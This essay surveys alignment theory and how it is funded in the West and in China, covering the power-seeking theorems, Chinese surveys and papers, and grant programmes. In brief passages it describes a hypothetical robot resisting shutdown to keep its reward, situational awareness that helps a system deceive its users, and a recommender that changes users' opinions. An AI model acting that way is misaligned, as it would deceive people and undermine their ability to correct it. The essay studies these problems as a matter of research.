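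The reader who spent 40 hours on the power-seeking paper gave it much more attention than a conference reviewer usually can. Another forum member spent a month on Turner's research, with Turner available to answer questions. But both were volunteers, and most posts don't attract anyone so thorough. The forum also had nobody to settle disagreements. The first reader thought people shouldn't cite the paper as a formal proof of a core argument about alignment. Turner thought he had already hedged it enough, and declined to go over the details again.

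In this case, the forum was better at recording later doubts. NeurIPS gave the paper a spotlight, which it reserves for stronger submissions. By 2023 Turner thought the paper's treatment of reward was misleading, and he could add a warning at the top of his forum post. The next year he wrote that he sometimes fantasized about retracting the paper so that it would stop giving people the impression that they could learn much about trained systems from optimal policies. His reason differed from the reader's, but the reader had been right to worry about how people would use the paper.

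*Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025) points out that these conferences have no official way to critique the papers they have published. Errors can therefore spread, and criticism ends up in informal channels where nobody evaluates it rigorously. The position paper proposes a separate conference track for such criticism. It argues that better reviewing before publication would probably not be enough, partly because reviewers have little incentive to review well.

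Academics can correct a paper by writing another one, as Turner and Tadepalli (2022) did when they dropped the assumption of optimal agents. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), a philosophy working paper from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, raises five challenges to the leading theorems, but it came three years after the forum dispute. LessWrong also has a slower form of review, in which users judge how well a year's posts have held up. The review for 2019 included Turner's original post, according to *TASP Ep 3 Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, the announcement of a podcast episode about the paper.

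The choice between the two systems is also becoming less stark. AAAI accepted MIRI's paper on corrigibility at a workshop in 2015 and had a special track on AI alignment at its 2025 conference. The field also has its new, donor-funded journal. It is too early to know whether the track or the journal will attract the kind of speculative work that used to appear only on forums. Peer review may itself depend on donors, as it does at the journal, at least while a field is too small to support its own publications.

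### Public money for theory

Governments funded some alignment theory long before they had programmes that named AI safety as their purpose. DARPA and the US National Science Foundation supported the first paper on assistance games, and military agencies supported Fern and colleagues' work on an assistant that has to infer its user's goal. The researchers had to fit this work into grants meant for broader subjects.

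The National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a grant program in 2023, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, worth about $20 million. Open Philanthropy provided part of the money. Applicants had to support their safety claims with mathematical or experimental evidence, and the NSF excluded projects that would make systems safer only as a by-product of making them perform better. A theorem about when a learning system stays within safe limits could fit these rules. An essay like Bostrom's would have had little chance, because it isn't about how to build a system and check that it is safe.

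Britain has gone further in paying for theory. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds risky research, gave its Safeguarded AI programme a budget of £59 million. The aim is for an AI system to deliver a proof with each plan. The coffee robot, for example, would submit a route to the coffee machine and a proof that, according to an agreed model of the kitchen, the chance of breaking the vase is below 1%. A much simpler program would then check the proof. This requires new mathematics for describing the world and stating what counts as harm, and ARIA has funded mathematicians to develop it. As with Bengio's guardrail, the guarantee depends on how accurate the model is, so a valid proof won't protect the vase if the model leaves it out.

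Few public funders have asked for conceptual alignment theory as directly as the UK government's AI Security Institute. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project with more than £15 million and grants of up to £1 million. By early 2026 the fund had grown to about £27 million, including money from OpenAI. The project's research agenda includes complexity theory, game theory and learning theory. It also covers debate between AI systems, where researchers still want to know what a judge can learn from debaters who play imperfectly or hide a flaw in a long argument.

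These sums are large by the field's standards. ARIA's programme alone has more than three times the roughly $19.9 million that Open Philanthropy gave to support CHAI in the six grants described above. Public money can now pay for theory on a scale that only a few donors could match.

Britain's public programmes are much weaker evidence that public money would have started the field. ARIA's programme came from David Dalrymple, who had been a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute and had outlined a similar plan on the Alignment Forum in 2022. Geoffrey Irving, the AI Security Institute's chief scientist, had proposed debate at OpenAI when it was a nonprofit, and the institute also presented its agenda on the Alignment Forum. Its partners in the Alignment Project include Canada's AI Safety Institute, but also Anthropic and Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy. Both programmes therefore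 drew on people and questions that donors and forums had already supported.

A public funder could have acted earlier. The National Science Foundation had Russell's application in 2016, seven years before it announced Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. But public programmes usually run on a fixed timetable and compare proposals, which makes it harder for them to back one unusual person quickly. The Alignment Project's smallest grants are about £50,000, well above the $30,000 that let Turner spend less time teaching and more time thinking.

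## What conceptual alignment theory have Chinese universities published?

Chinese universities publish a great deal about AI safety, and some of it is conceptual theory. Their researchers have organized the field's ideas in a long survey, proved a theorem about why safety training wears off, and proposed ways to live with machines more capable than people. Most of this work starts from problems that Western researchers had already posed.

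An early example is a 2021 review in Chinese by Huang Tiejun, Gao Wen and several colleagues. Huang and Gao are Peking University computer scientists who were on a committee that advises the government on AI. The review used Bostrom's 2014 book to summarize possible ways to align a generally intelligent machine, and cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

As late as 2023, a forum writer claimed that CSAGI was the only group in China doing technical alignment research. Its founder, Zhu Xiaohu, was using model theory, a branch of mathematical logic, to study "ontological crises". A coffee-making robot would have such a crisis if it began to describe the kitchen in terms of molecules and had to work out which molecules its owner meant by "coffee". This work is clearly conceptual theory, but MIRI had named the problem years earlier.

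The claim was probably too pessimistic even then. Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that tracks the subject, listed 13 safety research groups that October, according to its report *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). It later dropped five for publishing too little relevant work, merged two others and added four, which left 11.

### A map of the field

The best-known Chinese contribution is the 2023 survey by Ji and colleagues, which Western researchers often cite as an overview. Its corresponding author, Yaodong Yang, leads an alignment group at Peking University. The other authors include Gao, Concordia AI head Brian Tse, and researchers at Cambridge, Carnegie Mellon and the University of Southern California.

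The survey lists four aims for alignment: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality (RICE). For example, a robust coffee-fetching robot still behaves well when someone rearranges the kitchen. If it is interpretable, its owner can find out why it took a certain route. If it is controllable, she can stop it, and if it is ethical, it won't take a neighbour's coffee for her.

Ji and colleagues then divide the work into two parts. Forward alignment is training a system to meet a set of requirements. Backward alignment is checking whether it does, setting rules for its use and revising the requirements. If a test shows that the robot breaks vases, the owner adds a requirement not to break them and trains it again.

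Western theorists more often sort failures by cause, separating inner alignment from outer alignment, which means rewarding the right thing. The Peking scheme instead sorts work by stage. It has an obvious place for testing and regulation, which makes it more useful to someone running a project, but it is less useful for working out what went wrong.

Ji and colleagues concede that the causes of harmful behavior can be hard to tell apart. Suppose developers train a chatbot to be helpful and harmless, and it gives a detailed but harmful answer. If the people judging its answers would have scored this one low, the chatbot seems to have learned the wrong goal. If they had been rewarding detail, they would have scored it high, and the problem is the reward.

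The survey also has its own term, "double edge components", for features that make a system more useful but could make misalignment worse. One is situational awareness, a system's knowledge of what it is and how people are likely to react to it. This knowledge helps the system understand a request, but also helps it deceive the person who made it. The ideas behind the term come from Ajeya Cotra, Richard Ngo, Hubinger and others, and much of their work first appeared on the forums.

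The survey is less careful than its sources about power-seeking. Its intuitive explanation is that the best policy for "almost any" objective would involve seeking power, unless solid safety and moral constraints prevent this. It then cites Turner and colleagues' proof for decision processes that meet "some standard assumptions", but the proof requires symmetries that are rare.

### Why safety training wears off

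Developers first train a language model on a large amount of text, then on a much smaller set of examples of good behaviour. Researchers have known for some time that a little further training can undo the effects of the second stage. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), also from Yang's group, tries to explain why. It won a best-paper award in 2025 at ACL, the leading conference on language processing.

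In this argument, a language model is a way of compressing text. The better the model predicts the next word, the fewer bits it takes to record which word came next. A word that the model gave a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit, and a word that it gave 1/8 takes 3. How far a model can compress a set of texts is therefore a measure of how well it has kept what it learned from them.

If someone then trains the model on a small third set of texts, the theorem implies that its compression of each earlier set changes in inverse proportion to that set's size. If the original text is 10,000 times as large as the set of good examples, a model that gets 0.001% worse at compressing the original text gets roughly 10% worse on the good examples. The paper compares this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force pulls on both but stretches the weaker one much further.

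For this reason the paper calls the effect elasticity. In one experiment, the researchers trained models to write positive film reviews and then on negative ones. Models that had seen more positive reviews lost their positive tone faster at first, and then the decline slowed. The effect was stronger in larger models and those with more original training data.

*Language Models Resist Alignment* names the theorem's assumption about how probability is spread over possible texts as its main theoretical weakness. The experiments don't cover all of training, because that would have cost too much. It also isn't known how much data a model needs before it becomes elastic.

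"Resist" is a misleading word for this. The robot with a fixed reward function resisted its owner because it would have lost points if switched off. An elastic model drifts back towards whatever made up most of its training data, without any such incentive. The paper therefore formalizes a known engineering problem well, but we learn little from it about machines that protect their goals. If it is right, though, anyone who wants good behaviour to last should put more of it into the original training data.

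Yang's group has proved other results about training methods. In *Reward Generalization in RLHF* (2024), Qiu, Zeng and colleagues studied how to choose the answers that people compare when they train a chatbot. If the answers branch from shared openings, one comparison also gives information about other answers on the same branches. They derived how much this can reduce uncertainty about what people prefer, assuming that people judge honestly.

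### When people have a reason to lie

Ji and colleagues mention that some people who judge a model's answers might deliberately bias their judgments. *Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment in Sociotechnical Systems* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024), which Yang co-wrote, treats this kind of conflict as a research problem. A rule is incentive compatible if nobody can gain by misreporting what they want.

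For example, three housemates might share a coffee robot and want coffee of strength 4, 6 and 9 on a scale from 0 to 10. If they all ask for what they want and the robot averages their requests, it makes coffee of strength 6.3 or so. The one who wants 9 can raise that to about 6.7 by asking for 10, and the one who wants 4 can lower it to 5 by asking for 0. If the robot instead uses the middle request, it makes 6, and neither of them can get a better result by exaggerating.

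Zhang and colleagues suggest borrowing from three branches of economics. Mechanism design looks for rules like the one about the middle request. Contract theory deals with people whose efforts an employer can't fully observe, and Bayesian persuasion with influencing others by choosing what information to reveal. They present incentive compatibility between AI and society as a new problem. Theirs is probably the Chinese paper that tries hardest to pose one, but it offers a research programme and contains no theorem of its own. Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield had already applied the economics of contracts to alignment in 2018.

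Researchers at Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research also widened the problem, arguing, according to Concordia AI's summary of their paper, that developers should align an agent with human intentions, with how its surroundings behave and with limits on time and money, all at once. A robot that understands which coffee its owner wants can still fail her by taking all morning and spending her whole food budget to get it. This sensibly extends the usual definition, though dealing with surroundings and staying within limits are as much matters of competence as of aims.

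### Robots that explain themselves

The Chinese work closest to an assistance game is "In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment", which Yuan, Gao and colleagues published in *Science Robotics* in 2022. Its senior author, Song-Chun Zhu, directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence and co-wrote the Peking survey.

In their game, a person commands a team of robot scouts that must find a safe route across unknown and dangerous ground. The team has several goals, such as arriving quickly, exploring the area and collecting resources. The robots aren't told how much weight the commander gives each goal, so they propose plans, learn from whether she accepts them, and explain their decisions to her.

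As in an assistance game, the robots have to infer the reward function they serve. In the Berkeley model, the person knows the robot's starting beliefs and sees everything it sees, so she can in principle calculate what it now thinks she wants. But in Yuan and colleagues' model, she has to work this out from the robots' explanations. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023) describes her as updating her belief about what the robot believes, and correcting it accordingly.

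Suppose, for example, that one plan scores 9 for speed and 2 for resources, and another scores 4 for speed and 8 for resources. The second plan is better unless speed has more than about 55% of the weight. If the commander gives speed 50% and the robots think she gives it 30%, they propose the plan she wants and she has nothing to correct. But their next choice might depend on whether speed has more than 40% of the weight, and then they would get it wrong. If they tell her they are assuming 30%, she can correct them before that happens.

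To measure success, Yuan and colleagues compared the robots' values with the true ones, and people's estimates of the robots' values with the robots' actual values. They found evidence that both sides learned, according to *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023). A simulated human could not have shown this, because the question was whether people understand the explanations. The experiment is still a game with a short list of known goals, so the robots can be wrong about how much each goal matters but can't miss a goal altogether, the way the coffee robot missed the vase.

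The idea that each side should reason about the other also predates Yuan and colleagues' work. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) solved an assistance game using psychologists' models of how people teach and interpret one another. The human chooses actions that will teach the robot something, and the robot interprets them on that assumption. Yuan and colleagues added robots that explain themselves to the human.

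Western robotics researchers cite the paper. Both 2023 papers on human-robot teams cite it alongside the Berkeley work, and *GOMA* (2024), on robots that communicate while they help, cites it too. The Western theorems about power-seeking and shutdown described above don't rely on the paper.

It is also hard to call the paper purely Chinese. Zhu taught at the University of California, Los Angeles, until he moved to Beijing in 2020, and several of his co-authors were there too. DARPA had funded his group's research on explainable AI. Much of the work therefore came from an American university with public funding, so the paper is better evidence that alignment theory doesn't need forums and philanthropists than of what Chinese universities do by themselves.

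### Living with superintelligence

Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has written about the most speculative part of the subject. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) sets out a proposal by Zeng and 15 co-authors, three of whom, including Yang, are at Peking University.

Zeng and colleagues argue that people can't keep a superintelligent machine aligned just by imposing their values on it. They want people to supervise the machine from outside, with automated help, and keep the final decision. They also want the machine to develop something like empathy and an understanding of itself, so that it would care about people's welfare without being told to. Humans and machines would then shape their shared values together over time.

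An assistance game treats what the human wants as fixed. Under this proposal both sides may change, so agreement no longer shows that things have gone well. Suppose a person gives privacy a weight of 0.8 and a machine gives it 0.2. They agree perfectly if the machine moves to 0.8, but also if it persuades her to move to 0.2. Everitt and colleagues' recommender, which gains by changing its users' opinions, could reach agreement in the second way. Leaving the final decision to people only partly solves this, because the machine may already have influenced what they will decide. The proposal needs a rule for which changes in human values are legitimate, but it offers a vision of one without defining it.

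Zeng repeated this worry in January 2026, when he told the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, that current safety methods will probably not work on superintelligent AI, as Colville (2026) reports in *01.AI and DeepSeek in Kazakhstan*. This view is also common on the forums.

The philosopher Zhao Tingyang, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has questioned the goal of alignment. Writing in Chinese, he has warned that giving a powerful machine human desires and values could be dangerous, because people are selfish and often cruel. Western theorists can reply with Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which doesn't take people's present desires as they are, but Zhao's objection applies to simpler methods that infer values from what people do.

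Researchers at Tsinghua and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory made a more practical proposal in *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024). They want AI safety and capability to advance roughly in step, along the 45-degree line on a graph of one against the other. They call AI whose safety lags behind its capability "crippled".

But capability and safety have no common unit. If a model goes from refusing 90% of dangerous requests to refusing 99%, one can say that its safety has risen by a tenth or that its failures have fallen by nine tenths. Doubling the scale on the safety axis turns a 45-degree line into one at about 63 degrees. So the "law" is best read as a demand that developers put more effort into safety, which is reasonable but can't be proved or refuted.

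The same paper sorts safety methods into a ladder with three layers. The lowest makes a system roughly imitate human values, the next lets people check and correct its reasoning, and the highest has it reflect on its own behaviour. The ladder is modelled on Judea Pearl's account of causal reasoning, which rises from noticing patterns to predicting the effects of actions and then to imagining what would have happened otherwise. Everitt and colleagues built theorems on Pearl's work, whereas *Towards AI-45° Law* uses his ladder to arrange other people's methods. The paper also names five levels of trustworthiness, from perception up to collaboration.

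### How much Chinese safety research is theory?

The total has grown quickly. Concordia AI counted about 6 papers a month over seven months of 2023 and nearly 15 a month over the following six. By mid-2026 its database was growing by 50 to 60 papers a month, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* reports that roughly one in ten papers in the database comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory.

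These figures don't show how much of the research is theory. Alignment was the largest of Concordia's categories in 2024, but the definition covered any work on controlling what AI systems tend to do, and most of the alignment papers the report featured were about practical methods, such as making a model forget dangerous information. Concordia also counted only papers about frontier models, mainly large language models and systems for scientific research. This restriction would usually have excluded a theorem about a two-player game or an abstract decision process, and it would have excluded most of the Berkeley papers too. The database therefore probably understates how much theory Chinese researchers write.

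The papers Concordia selects give a rough idea of the balance. Its 2024 report describes attacks on chatbots, watermarks for machine-written text and many benchmarks. One benchmark, from Tianjin University, takes up a question from Western theory by testing models for "power-seeking" and "self-awareness". *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a Concordia newsletter, lists papers on aligning systems more capable than people. A later issue, *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, features work on agent security, the inner workings of models and AI for science.

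Newer researchers' foreign influences fit the same pattern. At an event described by Cognitive Revolution, Chinese researchers presenting their work credited Apollo Research, METR, Palisade Research, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute as earlier work or inspiration. All five are best known for testing real models and finding ways to keep them under control, though the British institute also funds theory.

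## Could Chinese universities support more work of this kind?

The Western theorists had five kinds of support: a senior professor whose reputation gave the subject credibility, freedom for students to choose unusual topics, some funding with few conditions, a respected venue that published the results, and readers who cared enough to argue about them. Chinese universities already have the professors and can publish in the same venues. They also have plenty of money, but little of it goes to people who can't yet say what they will find. Readers who care enough to argue about the results are even scarcer than this kind of funding.

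### Senior scientists

Several Chinese scientists of Russell's rank now work publicly on the risks of advanced AI. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, and his colleague Ya-Qin Zhang convened the International Dialogues on AI Safety with Russell and Bengio. This series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists began in Britain in October 2023. Participants in the first meeting called on AI developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety, and on governments to fund academic safety research in the same proportion.

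At a later meeting in Beijing, in March 2024, the participants proposed red lines for AI systems, including one that no system should unduly increase its own power. A theorist could start from that red line, because enforcing it requires some way to measure power, and Tarsney's theorem limits what any such measure can do. But the dialogues exist to produce agreed statements, and drafting a consensus is a poor way to study how to measure power.

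The international contacts did help in China. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, traces Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. It says their presence at events such as the British government's 2023 summit made safety a legitimate policy concern, though still a lower priority than economic growth. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that the engineer Zheng Nanning warned about loss of control at the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai. A student who wants to work on off switches can therefore point to famous Chinese scientists who think the subject matters.

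### Public money

China's spending on basic research nearly doubled between 2018 and 2023, from $16.5 billion to $31.9 billion (China Daily, *Report outlines path to stronger fundamental research in China*, 2026). The main funder, the National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), will back nearly 70,000 projects this year (Yicai Global, *China’s Basic Research Funder to Back Nearly 70,000 Projects*, 2026). Conceptual theory would cost very little by comparison, so support for it depends on who can apply and for what.

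By 2023, the NSFC had included alignment in a funding call, for a special programme on generative AI. One of the programme's six topics was how to make large models safe and align them with human values. In its guide to the programme, *“生成式人工智能基础研究”专项项目申请指南*, the NSFC treated alignment as one way to make models safer, alongside better control of their training data. Each project got 500,000 yuan, about $70,000, for one year, according to a notice to staff at Hong Kong Baptist University. That is more than twice the $30,000 that let Turner cut back on teaching. But Turner could not have applied, because the NSFC required a senior academic title and excluded doctoral students and postdocs.

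A call from late 2024, *“数据科学与人工智能前沿探索”专项项目申请指南* (2024), suits theorists better. The NSFC asked for research that starts from logic, rules and rationality, and warned against blindly racing for computing power. One aim of the call was a framework for reliable and controllable AI.

The NSFC also has a large research plan on interpretable AI, which pays for a good deal of theory, though of a different kind. In the current guide, *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2026年度项目指南* (2026), the NSFC offers about nine grants worth 22 to 30 million yuan in total. One is for a theory of how neural networks behave during training. No topic names alignment. The closest is a system that predicts the physical results of its actions and plans within limits on risk, and it must succeed at least 85% of the time on three kinds of task. Nobody could promise such a rate for a theorem about assistance games. The 2024 guide,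 *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2024年度项目指南* (2024), also offered grants for exploratory work on new topics, but the NSFC dropped that category in 2026.

The separate national programme for new-generation AI is more practical. Projects in its first 2026 call, *新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项2026年度第一批公开项目申报指南* (2026), last two years and should all promote open source and domestic use.

One change in 2026 could make such work easier to fund. In *国家自然科学基金委员会信息科学部关于征集2026年度重大非共识项目立项建议的通告* (2026), the NSFC's information science department invited proposals for "major non-consensus projects". These are important and risky, and experts disagree about them so much that ordinary review would probably reject them. Grants are usually between 1 and 10 million yuan for up to five years, and can be increased in stages. Over five years, 10 million yuan is nearly $300,000 a year, about a quarter of the annual funding CHAI first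 received from Open Philanthropy. A proposal to work out when machines have reason to resist shutdown would fit the description of a non-consensus project well. It would still have to compete with disputed ideas from the rest of information science, and its author would need an institution willing to officially endorse it.

### Donors at home and abroad

Private donors could in principle pay for what the NSFC won't. By ChinaTalk's figures, Chinese charities received about $21 billion in 2023 (American ones received $557 billion), and roughly a tenth of it went to scientific research. One per cent of that research money would be about $21 million, slightly more than the total of Open Philanthropy's six grants to support CHAI. But companies supply 77% of the donations, and most of the money goes to established causes such as health and education. The Charity Law of 2016 also places charitable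 work under the leadership of the Communist Party, so donors have little reason to start with a subject that officials haven't endorsed.

The New Cornerstone Science Foundation is the nearest thing to a patron for theorists. In 2022, the technology company Tencent pledged it 10 billion yuan over ten years. The foundation pays the theorists it selects up to 3 million yuan a year for five years and lets them choose their own problems. It funds mathematics, the physical sciences, biology and medicine, so an alignment theorist would probably have to apply as a mathematician.

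Western donors can't easily fund this work in China. A law passed in 2016 and in force since 2017 requires foreign non-profits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, and puts the public-security authorities in charge of the system. ChinaTalk cites research by Shawn Shieh, who found that many Chinese non-profits used to get 80% to 90% of their money from abroad, but a few years after the law got the same share from Chinese sources.

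The law exempts academic exchange between foreign and Chinese universities, which other rules govern, so Berkeley and Peking University could still run a joint project. A grantmaker such as Coefficient Giving is not exempt. ChinaTalk doubts that Beijing would let foreigners fund Chinese organizations on a large scale even if it fully accepted the case for AI safety.

### Papers and time

Chinese computer science departments often judge researchers by the China Computer Federation's list, which sorts conferences and journals into three classes. NeurIPS, ICML and AAAI have long been in the top class. Assistance games and the power-seeking theorems were both published at NeurIPS and needed little computing, so a young lecturer in Beijing who proved something similar and published it there would get full credit.

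Much of the other theory would earn less, because only four of the eighteen ideas in the tally above first appeared in the main programme of one of those three conferences. Corrigibility and deceptive alignment were not among them. An author who needed promotion would have had good reason to write something else.

The government has tried to loosen this system. In 2020 the education and science ministries told universities to stop counting journal papers and to judge people by a few representative works. This should help someone who proves one good theorem in three years, but somebody has to decide which works are good, and a committee without an alignment specialist will be tempted to go by the name of the conference. Many universities also give new lecturers about six years to win promotion or leave, which makes it risky to work on a problem that may take four years to state properly.

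A newer scheme goes much further, with grants that last 15 years. The NSFC's director, Dou Xiankang, announced it in September 2026, according to the Turkish newspaper report *Çin'de 15 yıllık kesintisiz araştırma fonu dönemi*. The first 44 recipients, nine of them from abroad, don't have to publish regularly or make quick discoveries. The NSFC will check only that they are still active in research. The funding doubles after five years and again after ten, so recipients get more than half of it in the last five.

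The scheme is for men under 35 and women under 38. *2026年国家自然科学基金项目申请新政策新要求* (2026), the NSFC's rule changes for the year, lets people apply while still working abroad if they have signed at least a provisional contract with a Chinese institution. That would suit a Chinese researcher finishing a postdoc at CHAI, but it would not have suited Turner in 2019 or most other people at the stage when they choose a subject, because few people win these grants and they must already look outstanding.

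Doctoral students depend mostly on their supervisors for funding. The NSFC has made some small grants directly to students since 2023, but the shortage of jobs after the doctorate may be the larger obstacle. ChinaTalk's author met many talented people in Beijing who would have liked to work on AI safety full-time, and found that most were expected to get a "real" job eventually. Their only options in the field were a poorly funded doctoral track and a handful of posts.

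### Somewhere to argue

The most pessimistic account of Chinese discussion of AI safety comes from Lao Mein, a LessWrong user who wrote *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* in April 2023. He had looked through China's effective altruist, rationalist and AI safety forums and found mostly expatriates and people living outside China, who wrote in English and largely repeated or translated Western ideas. In a follow-up that May, *AI Safety in China*, he guessed that 10 to 20 people in the country had jobs in the field.

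Readers of the first post complained that it offered almost no evidence. One said that an interview they gave the magazine *Sanlian Lifeweek* about AI safety got more than 100,000 views on WeChat and only positive comments. Lao Mein himself said colleagues found the subject interesting and would consider changing jobs to work on it if the pay were good. His estimate of the field's size is also badly out of date. By Concordia AI's count, monthly output of papers on the safety of frontier models rose by more than half between June 2025 and April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

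More papers don't necessarily lead to more debate. The newsletter essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* reviewed years of public comments by three senior scientists and found the comments broadly reasonable but sometimes vague, as if nobody had ever criticized them as harshly as people on LessWrong criticize one another. That is one writer's impression of interviews and speeches, and Western professors can be vague in speeches too. But criticism of that kind did improve Turner's paper.

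Chinese theorists could get this without a website of their own. They read English and can send drafts to Berkeley. Some already have close contacts in California or Britain. Yaodong Yang, whose Peking University group wrote the papers on elasticity and alignment, took his doctorate at University College London, and Song-Chun Zhu taught in Los Angeles for years. The three weeks of talks at MIRI in 2016 needed only a host, some rooms and about 50 guests. A Chinese mathematics institute could hold something similar next summer if one professor asked for it.

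### Two groups

CSAGI, the small group that studies ontological crises, had hardly any of these advantages. Its founder, Zhu Xiaohu, has a master's degree from Nanjing University and began working on the safety of general AI in 2016, according to Foresight Institute's *Ontological anti-crisis and AI safety*. CHAI opened the same year. Zhu has also provided AI training for individuals and large companies.

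His theory concerns an agent's ontology, the list of things it believes the world contains. In *Xiaohu Zhu*, an outline on the Future of Life Institute's site, he proposes upper and lower bounds on the ontology a task needs, and lists ways in which ontologies can intersect, evolve or absorb one another. A coffee robot whose ontology includes cups and coffee but not vases can't represent the instruction to leave the vase alone, so a lower bound for its task would presumably have to include the vase. If the robot later starts to think in molecules, the theory should make it possible to tell whether the old instruction still has a meaning. Zhu says he has completeness and incompleteness results, but the outline doesn't include proofs.

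Lao Mein reported in 2023 that Zhu was paying for everything himself and could not work out how to get funding from Western non-profits. Chinese effective altruists hadn't helped either, perhaps because each side assumed the other would already have been in touch. Zhu confirmed that a lack of money was slowing the work.

He could apply to the NSFC, but it would be difficult. Under its application rules, *申请规定* (2026), someone whose employer isn't a registered host institution may apply for only two types of grant, and needs a host's consent and a written contract. An applicant with neither a doctorate nor a senior title also needs recommendations from two senior researchers in the field. So one sympathetic professor could make the work possible, much as Tadepalli did for Turner, but an outsider would have to find that professor first.

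Yang's group was well placed to get support from the start. It has a university's backing, a steady supply of students and NSFC grants, which it acknowledges in its papers. It also chose a problem with an obvious use, since developers want safety training to last, and tested its theorem on real models. Zhu asked a stranger question and has published much less, so it is hard to know whether funders overlooked good work. The comparison can't show whether Chinese institutions are hostile to speculative theory, because Western donors, who had paid for plenty of it, didn't fund him either.

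### What the state wants

People who doubt that China will build this kind of theory usually point to the state's priorities. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, says the Chinese AI community is less concerned with when general AI will arrive than with useful applications. In 2026 officials became worried about OpenClaw, a popular program that lets AI agents act on a user's computer, and universities responded quickly. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* lists a security framework from Tsinghua and the payments company Ant Group, and a security audit tool from the Beijing AI Safety Institute. Zeng Yi, who leads that institute, has written about humans and superintelligent machines shaping their values together, but the immediate need was for a security audit tool.

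ChinaTalk argues that government attention can't replace independent organizations that support an idea before the state decides it matters. This fits the history of alignment theory well, because no ministry was asking for a theory of AI off switches in 2014.

The opposite view is that the state could build a centre much faster than donors did. One reader of Lao Mein's post, who had done business in China, wrote that Chinese leaders readily follow technical arguments and move very quickly once they have decided. Song-Chun Zhu's career supports this. A state-backed institute opened under him in 2020, the year he returned to China, on a scale few Western theorists could expect. But it works mainly on building general AI, and a safety body might not get the same treatment. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025 as a counterpart to other countries' safety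 institutes, began as a network of people with jobs elsewhere and had no staff or budget of its own.

Political support has grown since then. In July 2026 Xi Jinping spoke at the World AI Conference for the first time. According to Trivium China, a research firm, he raised existential risks from AI and called for new laws and systems to monitor risk. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2026) reports that in September the country's AI regulator flagged loss of control as a danger. If officials want to prevent loss of control, somebody will have to define it, and a call for proposals on that question would be ordinary for the NSFC.

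Such a call would probably produce good work on problems that people have already stated, such as corrigibility or guardrails with guarantees. It is much less likely to uncover new problems, because whoever writes the call has to know what to ask for. The 15-year grants are more promising for finding new problems. A recipient could let two or three students spend years on a question that no official has heard of, as long as the university didn't demand papers from them in the meantime.
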